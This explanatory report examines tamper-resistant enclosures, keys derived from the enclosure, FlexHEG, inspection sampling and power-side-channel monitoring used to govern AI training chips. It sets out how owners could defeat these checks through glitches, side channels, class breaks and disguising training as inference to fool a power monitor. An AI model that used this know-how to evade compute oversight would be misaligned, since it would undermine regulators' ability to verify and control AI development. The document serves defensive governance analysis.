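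The panel can also make the system harder to deceive. An attacker who has built a copy of the computer could learn how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this attack using their measurements. When they chose the panel's settings at random, the attacker no longer knew which signal to send. With a wide enough range of frequencies, fewer than 10% of insertions still escaped detection.

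### Keys derived from the enclosure

Meshes and radio sensing need power to detect an attack as it happens. An unpowered enclosure can still protect a secret if the secret depends on the enclosure being intact. Such an enclosure acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF).

*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) analyses a foil that wraps around a whole circuit board. It contains two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. The capacitance between the electrodes varies slightly from place to place, and no two foils are the same. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures these values and converts them into a key, which decrypts the device's other secrets. If someone has drilled through the foil while the power was off, the measurements give the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

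Temperature, humidity and age also change the measurements, so the device has to correct small errors. Suppose five cells of the foil read 10110 at the factory, and the device has to protect the secret bit 1. It writes that bit five times, as 11111, and stores a public record, 01001, which has a 1 wherever 11111 differs from the readings. Later it compares new readings with the record in the same way. If heat has changed the third cell, the readings are 10010 and the comparison gives 11011. Most of these digits are 1, so the device recovers the secret. If a drill has changed the first three cells, the readings are 01010 and the comparison gives 00011, so the device recovers 0 instead of 1.

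But the attacker knows where they drilled and can ignore the damaged cells. The last two digits of the comparison are both 1, which reveals the secret.

A real design must therefore prevent an attacker who reads the undamaged cells from working out the rest. Maringer and Hiller calculate that, in one practical scenario, the foil needs at least 459 cells to give the security of a 128-bit key. With 1,400 cells, a design can reach that level if the attack destroys 18% of the cell values, or 36% if the attacker can measure the remaining cells more precisely. These results are theoretical and do not show how much of the foil a particular drill would destroy.

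Correcting more errors makes the device more reliable but less sensitive to damage, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes as a dilemma. Maringer and Hiller mention target failure rates of one in a million or one in a billion per attempt to recover the key. If 100,000 chips each started once a day, one would fail about every ten days at the first rate and about every 27 years at the second. A chip that fails because of a noisy measurement can try again, unless it has mistaken the failure for tampering and erased its key.

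Recovering the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an intruder while the device is running. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to combine the two methods. Once the device has recovered its key, the same sensing circuit monitors the enclosure and deletes the key if it detects an attack.

An enclosure-derived key is better at protecting secrets than at preventing use of the chip. To make a damaged chip useless, the key would have to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need only one decrypted copy of that firmware to run every chip of the same design, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak one.

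### The FlexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a design that combines the guarantee processor described earlier with a secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places the enclosure around the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne propose a version that adds the Interlock, through which all data enters and leaves the accelerator.

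In that version, data from another FlexHEG device would arrive encrypted. The Interlock would decrypt it inside the enclosure, where the guarantee processor could examine it before or while the accelerator used it. The Interlock would encrypt the results before they left the enclosure. An owner who tapped a cable outside would see only encrypted data and would have to breach the enclosure to get the unencrypted data.

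The Interlock's position determines how much data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with other GPUs and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, which is easier to replace than part of the accelerator. But GPUs in the same server can exchange data over fast links that bypass that card. An enclosure around a single GPU would leave those links exposed, so a design based on the network card would need to enclose all the GPUs that share them, or protect the links separately.

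The kind of enclosure needed depends on the policy. If a regulator only wants truthful reports of past work, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, provided that tampering with many devices would be noticed. If the chip has to keep obeying a limit in future, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. An owner who doesn't care about being caught could keep using a chip after breaking a tamper-evident seal.

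FlexHEG was still mostly a proposal in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. These measurements could help identify the accelerator's workload, but the prototype doesn't test an enclosure. A talk on physical protection for FlexHEG at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) included a warning that an adversary with enough time could image a chip, modify it and extract its secrets. The radio experiments from the same year tested one possible alarm, but in a desktop computer, which produces far less heat than a rack of accelerators.

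Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that could fit existing data centres. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the enclosure could be ready to deploy within one to three years. A full FlexHEG programme might cost $10 million to $100 million. Building the system into new accelerators would be more secure, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

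### One strong wall or thousands of small gates

FlexHEG relies on one boundary for its security, whereas Petrie's embedded off-switch relies on thousands of blocks that are exposed on the chip, and one voltage glitch may affect them all. Ansari considers FlexHEG's enclosed processor easier to harden but notes that it creates a single point of failure.

An attacker can gain more from breaching a larger enclosure because it can hold more accelerators. If a breach costs $100,000, the cost per accelerator is $100,000 when the enclosure holds one, but about $1,400 when it holds a rack of 72. A larger enclosure also has more surface where a flaw could occur.

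The two designs could work together. An enclosure would keep lasers and probes away from the blocks, and the blocks would still limit an attacker who got through the enclosure. Combining them would be most useful if they didn't share a power supply or an alarm, because one disturbance could otherwise defeat both.

### Heat, cables, repairs and shipping

A hardware security module can sit inside a sealed block of resin because it produces little heat. An Nvidia B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts. One option is to place the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but all the heat then has to pass through that layer. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

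ΔT = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area).

Suppose the layer is 0.1 millimetres thick and covers 16 square centimetres. Ordinary plastic film conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the difference would be

1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375°C,

which would destroy the chip. A material that conducted heat 25 times as well would reduce this to 15°C. Even that would use up some of the cooling system's margin.

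The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Both methods need openings or joints that designers must also protect.

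Cables also have to pass through the enclosure's wall, and someone can tap them without damaging it, so the data has to be encrypted with keys that the owner cannot read. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES in 2026, encrypts the links among all 72 of its GPUs and 36 CPUs. This removes an important obstacle for FlexHEG, although it doesn't show that the keys would be safe from an owner who attacked the chips. A rack-sized enclosure could keep most of the fast cables inside, but every design needs power cables, which encryption cannot protect.

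The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing within a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only a 2.5% chance of getting through the year without a failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. Eight spares would give the rack a 98% chance of still having 72 working GPUs after a year, but they would add about 11% to the cost of its GPUs, and a longer period would require more spares. They add that spares would suit the NVL72 better than Google's accelerators. The NVL72's GPUs connect through central switches, while Google's accelerators form a grid in which one failure disrupts the routes between others.

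If technicians have to open the enclosure, an owner can disguise tampering as maintenance. Staat and colleagues consider a radio system better than a mesh in this respect, because it can record a new reference after a repair, while a mesh can't be opened and resealed. But an owner who controlled the recording could install a probe first and record the altered machine as normal. The regulator would need someone trustworthy present at each repair, or have to send the whole enclosure back to the manufacturer.

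Shipping causes a similar problem because the chip is unplugged and out of the regulator's sight. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying continuous power in transit, as shippers do for some refrigerated goods. A battery inside the enclosure would also work until it ran down. After that, the loss of power would be indistinguishable from an attack, and Staat and colleagues say a radio system must treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity. A key derived from the enclosure needs no battery, but it must survive the temperatures and knocks of the journey and still fail if someone drills into the enclosure.

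### One false alarm a day

An alarm that almost never fails on one chip can still fail often in a data centre. Suppose that a tamper-responding enclosure disables its chip by mistake with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each day. One chip would run for about 274 years on average before this happened. But an owner with 100,000 chips would expect to lose

100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 chip a day,

or 365 a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the lost chips would cost about $11 million a year. The cost of interruptions could be larger, because a training run may use thousands of chips that have to wait for one another. To lose only one chip a year, the owner would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 36.5 million per chip per day.

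Putting many chips in one enclosure doesn't reduce the average number of chips disabled by false alarms if the false-alarm rate per enclosure stays the same and each alarm disables every chip inside. With 72 chips in each, the owner would have about 1,389 enclosures and a false alarm every 72 days, but each alarm would disable 72 chips.

Showing that an alarm is reliable enough would take a large trial. If testers see no false alarms in n days of operation, they can be 95% confident only that the daily rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 chip-days without a false alarm, for example 1,000 chips running for 300 days. Staat and colleagues tested a single server for ten days, which would have been far too little to show this even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand.

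Designers could require two different sensors to trigger before the chip responds. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day and detects 95% of attacks. If they are independent, requiring both would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1 in a million but lower detection to about 90%. Responding to either would raise detection to 99.75% and roughly double the false alarms. If heat or vibration can set off both sensors together, requiring both would prevent fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

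### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the chip responds. The mildest response is to erase the device key. The chip can no longer sign reports or prove its location, but it may still be able to train models. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the regulator can investigate any that stop sending it. This works if the regulator can send an inspector or withhold licences, but not if the owner no longer needs attestation.

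O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger version in which the chip erases a key it needs to start up. Some commercial hardware security modules already do this. Both versions require the key to be in memory that the chip can erase, but an H100 keeps its identity key in fuses, which retain their contents without power.

A chip could disable itself when it detects tampering by blowing fuses throughout its circuits. The manufacturer could design the circuits to work only with a particular pattern of fuses, and a tamper alarm would change thousands or millions of them at once. This would be hard to reverse, but the manufacturer would have to build the fuses into the chip from the start. A component added to existing chips could instead destroy critical circuits with high voltage. More experimental proposals use a thin reactive layer to melt part of the chip, or materials that crack the silicon.

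| Response | What the attacker loses | What the attacker may keep | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the device key | Signed reports and proof of location | A chip that can still compute | Manufacturer could install a new key |
| Erase a key needed to start | Use of the chip as well | A way to restart it, with a leaked copy of the firmware | Manufacturer could install a new key |
| Blow fuses across the chip | Use of the chip, if enough fuses blow | A dead chip to study | Owner loses the chip |
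| Destroy the circuits physically | Use of the chip and possibly its stored data | Fragments to study | Owner loses the chip, and neighbouring parts may suffer damage |

All these responses need stored energy inside the enclosure, or an attacker could stop them by cutting the power. They also have to finish before the attacker reaches the sensor or the wires that trigger them. Key erasure needs less energy than destroying a chip and can happen quickly.

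A saboteur could also trigger a destructive response on purpose to ruin the hardware. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming their radio alarm would gain an attacker nothing, because it would only set off the alarm, but this assumes that the attacker wants the secrets. The metal case would weaken a jamming signal, but an employee with a drill could still destroy a rack of accelerators by damaging its enclosure. For most owners, a sensible compromise would be to erase keys at the first sign of tampering and destroy the chip only if several sensors confirmed a breach. A regulator that expected an open attack by a state might not accept the delay.

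### Attacks that leave the case closed

Most enclosure alarms detect changes in the enclosure, so they cannot detect someone who records the chip's power use from outside. The enclosure can still make both power measurement and glitching harder by keeping the owner away from the circuit board. The AMD glitch attack, for example, worked by controlling a voltage regulator on the board. If the regulator were inside the enclosure, the owner could disturb only the incoming supply, and the regulator and its capacitors would smooth out many brief glitches before they reached the chip.

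| Defence | Opening the case | Side channels | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Leaves evidence | No effect | No effect |
| Mesh or radio alarm | Detects it while powered | Keeps probes off the board | Keeps wires and coils off the board |
| Enclosure-derived key | Protects the key even without power | Keeps probes off the board | Keeps wires and coils off the board |
| Metal shielding | Adds a barrier | Weakens emissions, not power signals | Weakens electromagnetic pulses, not voltage glitches |
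| Filters and regulators inside the enclosure | No effect | Weaken power signals | Weaken voltage glitches |
| Masking and limits on key use | No effect | Make the key harder to extract | Little effect |
| Voltage and clock detectors | No effect | No effect | Detect some glitches |
| Duplicated checks | No effect | No effect | Make a successful fault less likely |

Maringer and Hiller go further and assume, without testing it, that power side-channel attacks on a wrapped circuit board are infeasible because an attacker can reach only the supply for the whole board. An enclosed accelerator would probably leak less information through its power cable than an exposed one, but a patient owner may still be able to exploit a weak signal.

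Suppose an attack on the exposed chip needs 250,000 measurements. If the enclosure's filters make the signal ten times weaker and the noise stays the same, the attack needs 100 times as many, or 25 million. A chip that signed 1,000 messages a second would provide them in about seven hours, while one limited to signing one report an hour would take more than 2,800 years. The limit would therefore protect the key far more than the filters would, as long as the owner couldn't use a glitch to remove it.

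## How much protection is enough

How strong a defence needs to be depends on which owner is attacking, how many chips they want to control and what they would lose if someone found out. Limiting a chip to one signature an hour may stretch a side-channel attack over thousands of years, but most defences only make an attack slower or more expensive.

### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. One tier is commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. He expects them to look mainly for software weaknesses, such as weak start-up checks that let them alter firmware, or errors in the code that checks licences. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop these attackers.

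Well-resourced non-state groups, which operate in countries that tolerate them, can buy the equipment for side-channel attacks and voltage glitches, but Ansari thinks they would attack selected chips rather than whole fleets. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits. Ansari argues that such attacks "do not scale", so even a state could not carry them out on thousands of chips.

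He concludes that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leaves evidence if a state attacks its own chips.

The published attacks don't fit these tiers very well. The glitch attack on AMD's server processors needed $42 of tools, and TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment, so any cloud company could afford both. A cloud company that doesn't attack its own chips is probably more worried about losing its supplier than about the price of the tools. Fear of discovery, which separates the three settings that Aarne and colleagues describe, may therefore predict an owner's behaviour better than their budget does.

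Current chips may not be well protected even against companies. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, Nvidia designed the H100's security features for clouds that several customers share, and these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Do physical attacks scale?

Ansari is right about circuit editing. If each edit took a week on a focused ion beam machine (an invented figure), altering 10,000 chips would take 200 machines nearly a year. But other attacks may take much less work. If a technician could modify one circuit board a day, 40 technicians could modify 10,000 in a working year. A state could easily employ 40 technicians, and the 2023 reports of assembly lines rebuilding graphics cards suggest a company could too.

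An attacker who has broken one chip may also be able to break the others without repeating the work. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who is sceptical of governed chips, writes that if the attacker needs custom hardware to extract a different key from each chip, the cost rises with every chip. But if the firmware on every chip contains the same programming error, one program can exploit it on all of them, which is called a class break. Rohlf thinks a mechanism can have lasting value only if the attacker's costs grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

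A physical attack on one chip can lead to a class break, an attack that works on every chip of the same type. Rohlf expects that a state could extract the firmware and search it for errors. This might take months of laboratory work on a single device, but the attacker could then use the resulting exploit on all the others. The claim that physical attacks do not scale is therefore true only of attacks that require physical work on each chip.

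Stolen keys also differ in how widely an attacker can reuse them. An attacker can use one chip's device key repeatedly, but only to impersonate that chip.

| What the attacker has | Cost of attacking another chip | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A physical modification that works | The same labour and parts again | Inspect chips for the modification |
| A program that exploits an error in every chip | Almost nothing | Issue an update, if the owner will install it |
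| One chip's device key | Another extraction | Revoke that key |
| A key that many chips share | Nothing | Revoke it, which also affects honest owners |
| The authority's licence-signing key | Nothing | Give every chip a new public key |

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through the supply chain. A state that inserted a backdoor (a hidden way past the protections) during design, manufacture or packaging could compromise an entire production run. Inspectors who compared finished chips with one another would find no difference, because all would contain it. They would need a trustworthy reference design, and the attacker might have altered that too. Rohlf similarly expects states to target the mechanism's source code and the computers of the engineers who write it.

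### When an attack pays

A simple condition brings these differences together. An attack pays if

F/N + c + E < V.

Developing the attack has a fixed cost F, and applying it to each of the owner's N target chips costs a further c. The owner gains V from each chip and faces an expected penalty per chip of E, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

The following figures are invented. Developing the attack costs $20 million, applying it costs $2,000 per chip, there is no penalty, and the owner gains $30,000 per chip. For 10,000 chips, the cost per chip is

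$20,000,000/10,000 + $2,000 = $4,000,

so the attack pays. For 100 chips, it is

$20,000,000/100 + $2,000 = $202,000,

and it does not. The owner breaks even at about 714 chips.

A high fixed cost therefore protects well against owners of few chips but poorly against owners of many. This protection lasts only until someone publishes the attack. If a published method reduced the next attacker's fixed cost to $100,000, the attack would be profitable for anyone with four chips. In the AMD attack, for example, the researchers did the difficult work once and described tools that anyone could buy.

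If either the cost per chip or the expected penalty exceeds $30,000, the attack is never profitable, however many chips the owner has. Designers can raise the cost per chip by giving every chip different secrets and making each one hard to reach. A regulator can raise the expected penalty, but only for an owner it can punish.

Dividing by N can mislead when a few altered chips change what the whole fleet can do. In the earlier example of two clusters linked by two compromised chips, the right comparison is between total cost and total gain. Altering the two chips would cost just over $20 million. If the joint training run were worth $100 million to the owner, the attack would pay, even though the cost of about $10 million per chip far exceeds a gain of $30,000 per chip.

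The gain also depends on what else the owner can buy. Nobody would spend $30,000 to free a governed chip if an equally good ungoverned one cost only $10,000 more than the governed one. If ungoverned chips are scarce or slower, the mechanism still makes computing power harder to get, though this effect shrinks as ungoverned chips improve. In that case, Rohlf goes too far in arguing that a mechanism gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it. Rohlf's reason is that an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it needs.

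### Different designs and newer chips

If governed chips came in several designs, an attacker might have to develop a new attack for each. Under the invented figures, an owner with 10,000 chips split equally between 20 designs would spend $20 million on developing an attack for each group of 500 chips. The total cost would be $42,000 per chip, and the attack would no longer be profitable. With ten designs, the attack would cost $22,000 per chip and would still be profitable.

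Twenty independent designs are unrealistic while one company dominates the market. Designs from different companies may also share parts. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for its guarantee processor. Both are open designs for a root of trust. Open designs are easier for outsiders to check, but an error in one would affect every chip that used it.

Using more chip designs can even help an attacker who needs only two chips to link two clusters, because the attacker can choose the weakest design. A regulator could forbid owners to mix designs within a cluster, but this would make repairs and upgrades harder.

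Replacing broken hardware limits how long an attack is useful. Suppose the $30,000 gain builds up evenly over five years. If the regulator can retire a broken design after one year, the gain falls to $6,000 per chip, and an owner needs at least 5,000 chips to break even instead of 714.

This works only if the owner has to stop using the old chips. A cloud company that needs valid attestations to keep its customers would probably replace its old chips. An owner who has disabled the throttle and needs no attestation can ignore the announcement. Rohlf similarly argues that software updates are difficult to enforce when the adversary possesses the mechanism. Replacement would also take years.

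### Inspecting a sample of chips

Tamper evidence deters attacks only through the expected penalty, since it doesn't make them harder or more expensive. It is enough if an inspector can reach the chips, the attack leaves a trace, the owner cares about being caught, and discovery comes early enough to be useful. An inspector who finds a broken seal six months after an illegal training run can punish the owner, but the model already exists and the owner may have copied it elsewhere.

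The sampling calculation used earlier for new chips also applies to chips in service. If an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet, a random sample of 300 will reveal at least one altered chip with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If inspectors miss half of them, each chip they examine has only a 0.5% chance of producing a discovery, and the probability becomes

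1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

They would have to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

A 78% chance of discovery may still be enough for deterrence. At the invented prices, an owner of 100,000 chips who altered 1,000 of them would spend $22 million and gain $30 million, for a profit of $8 million. The fine needed to cancel that profit on average would be about $8.4 million if the chance of discovery were 95%, and about $10.3 million if it were 78%. Missing half the altered chips is therefore a much smaller problem than being unable to collect the fine.

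But the 78% figure holds only if inspectors miss altered chips at random. If they miss half because half of all owners use a method that leaves no visible trace, examining more chips will never catch those owners. Attaching a passive probe to the power supply and removing it before the inspectors arrive could be such a method.

As with new chips, sampling will rarely catch an owner who alters only two chips to link two clusters. Inspectors would have to examine about 78,000 of 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, so they would do better to trace the cables between the clusters.

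Ansari bases his model for states on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA compares countries' records with physical inventories and uses inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. According to an assessment Ansari cites, inspections of data centres need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. He describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. The highest level, which includes inspections at short notice and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet feasible, according to the scheme's designers.

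The IAEA can only inspect countries that have agreed to let it in. If a country refuses AI inspectors, they have no chance of finding an altered chip, however many chips they had planned to examine. The refusal may be good evidence of cheating, but suspicion won't deter a country that doesn't mind being caught. Both the probability of detection and the penalty in the cost condition can therefore fall to zero when the regulator most needs them.

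### Measuring a chip from outside

Inspectors could leave a measuring device behind. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp adapted a side-channel attack method for regulators. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and tried to tell from the chip's power draw whether it was training an AI model, running one (inference), or doing something else.

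The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each one during inference and three kinds of training, and they tested the classifier on models that were not in its training data. It classified five-second recordings correctly 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Reducing the measurement rate by a factor of 256 lowered the accuracy only to about 95%, so a regulator might not need very fast equipment.

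Training is recognisable from a GPU's power draw because it involves more steps than inference. During training, a model processes data, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, then updates the parameters. Inference involves only the first step. The update spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the GPU draws less power, in a distinctive pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. One used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters added to the model. The ranges below show the uncertainty across the seventeen models.

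| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the parameters in small pieces between inference steps | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Hiding brief LoRA updates in decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra rule for detecting updates | 90–100% | 98–100% |

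The extra rule checks for the short dip in power during an update. The researchers set it so that it added no false alarms on their genuine recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had not used to set it.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. Even if the disguise worked, an owner would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to do the same training in the same time. The hardest disguise to detect used LoRA, which is of limited use because it adapts an existing model and gives the developer less freedom than full training.

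The experiment was much easier than monitoring a frontier data centre. It used one GPU, whereas frontier training uses thousands that exchange data and wait for one another. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, in some cases because the researchers had adjusted the program, but a larger system might take more than five seconds between updates. The inference programs read text but did not generate any, so the classifier was not tested on a chatbot writing an answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the four disguises they tested are only a start. The classifier performed better on new models than on a new kind of disguise, and an owner with a reason to cheat would keep inventing new disguises.

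False alarms could also be a problem. If the classifier mislabeled 3% of recordings from honest inference customers as training, one recording from each of 100,000 of their GPUs would produce 3,000 false alarms. The regulator could wait for several suspicious recordings from the same GPU, but this would help less if the classifier kept mislabeling the same program.

### What the regulator has to trust instead

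An outside probe doesn't rely on the device key, the chip's firmware or its usage meter, so stealing the key would not help an owner change the current in the cable. The GPU's own sensors can provide similar information. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used them to detect training, with an average accuracy of 98.2% across twenty families of disguises. But the owner's software reads those sensors, so the owner can make up the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, and improving the classifier can't prevent that.

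The regulator would have to trust the probe instead. The probe needs to prove that its recordings are genuine and recent, which probably requires its own key. The owner of the building has plenty of time to attack the probe. An owner could also try to power the GPU through a second cable, or connect another device to the first cable to change the pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need tamper-resistant probes, physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

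A simple probe would still be useful, because a regulator could choose its own supplier and replace a broken probe design without replacing any accelerators. An owner who wanted to hide a training run would have to deceive two systems that share no key or firmware. But the probe might record too much, since researchers have used similar signals to recover details of neural networks. A company that didn't want a regulator to see its model would have good reason to ask who could read the recordings.

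Some measurements need no access to the building. Ansari mentions electricity meters and infrared images, which can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Neither can distinguish AI training from other large calculations, such as climate simulations, and he found no published estimate of how often they would raise a false alarm. A regulator could use them to decide where to send inspectors, but not to find out what a particular chip had computed.

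### The case for using imperfect chips now

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms can argue that a regulator should compare them with the self-reported totals it relies on today. A mechanism that costs $10 million to defeat would still improve on self-reporting, because many owners wouldn't spend that much or would lose their business if caught.

Similar technology already works commercially without being perfect. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites iPhones, which reject unauthorised apps, and Google's data centres, where the company remotely checks that nobody has compromised its chips. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's security processor has held up well but thinks the comparison is weak, because a state would invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

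A second argument is that waiting is also risky. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI hardware changes take a long time to reach the market, so researchers who wait for a crisis will be too late. They want governments to have the tools and decide later whether to use them. Ansari adds that few companies can currently make advanced chips, and that governments will lose the power to require new features if production spreads. He suggests starting with existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and saving more secure designs for international agreements.

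The danger is that governments will treat an early mechanism as stronger than it is. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, suggests that the technology could let countries export AI chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. If those guarantees later fail, the exporter will have replaced a partly effective control with one that doesn't work. O'Gara and colleagues also hope that verification could reduce the need for export controls, but they think governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing them, and would probably still want several layers of defence.

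### The case for testing first

Designers can misjudge how hard their own chips are to attack, as Raspberry Pi did with the RP2350. Without independent tests, a regulator would have to guess an attack's fixed cost and cost per chip, which together determine whether it is profitable. RAND, in a report that Ansari quotes, similarly calls for more research into whether these mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession.

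Participants consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked standards for the most demanding kind of security testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. In such tests, the testers would match the skills and resources of the attackers a system is supposed to resist. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing. The paper discloses the conflict and says that RAND arranged independent reviews to address it. The recommendation covers AI systems in general, but the RP2350 results independently support testing governed chips.

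Testing cannot prove that a chip is secure. If ten teams with $1 million each fail to break it, a team with $20 million might still succeed. Publishing a successful attack also makes it cheaper for the next attacker. Testers can reduce this risk by starting with prototypes, before the manufacturer has sold chips it cannot repair.

A regulator can start using a mechanism before testing is finished. For example, it can collect usage reports from an untested meter and treat them as one piece of evidence among several. But it should postpone any decision that would be dangerous if the reports were false, such as allowing exports to a country that it would otherwise exclude.

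### The case against relying on chips in a hostile state

A hostile state can meet every part of the cost condition. It faces no penalty, it can spread the fixed cost over all the chips in the country, and it may value a training run far above the market price of computing time. With 100,000 chips and the invented gain of $30,000 each, even a fixed cost of $1 billion would not deter it, because the attack would cost only $12,000 per chip. Rohlf thinks fault injection and side-channel attacks are usually within reach of a state that can obtain large numbers of devices, and concludes that a mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value.

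Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed chips that rival countries could all trust because the designs would be open to inspection and would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". Open designs would help countries check for backdoors, but resisting tampering by a state is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

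Nvidia objects that hackers would exploit a built-in off-switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use the company's GPUs, and compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust such systems less.

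The comparison is fair for an off-switch under one authority's control, because anyone who stole that authority's signing key could threaten to stop issuing licences or issue their own. It is weaker for a meter that only reports usage, because such a meter could not turn off a hospital's scanner. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the post after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips. In the post, Reber praises optional software that the customer controls, but Nvidia now plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

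Even if a hostile state will eventually break a mechanism, the delay could be valuable. If an attack took two years to develop and frontier training runs kept doubling in size every six months, those runs would be about sixteen times larger by the time the state broke the mechanism. But a regulator could not know in advance whether the attack would take two years or two weeks, and a state that finished early would have a strong incentive to hide it.

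The regulator also has to decide before it knows how the buyer will behave. A country may be friendly when it buys 100,000 chips and hostile three years later, while the chips are still useful. By then it will have had three years to study them, and the seller cannot take them back.
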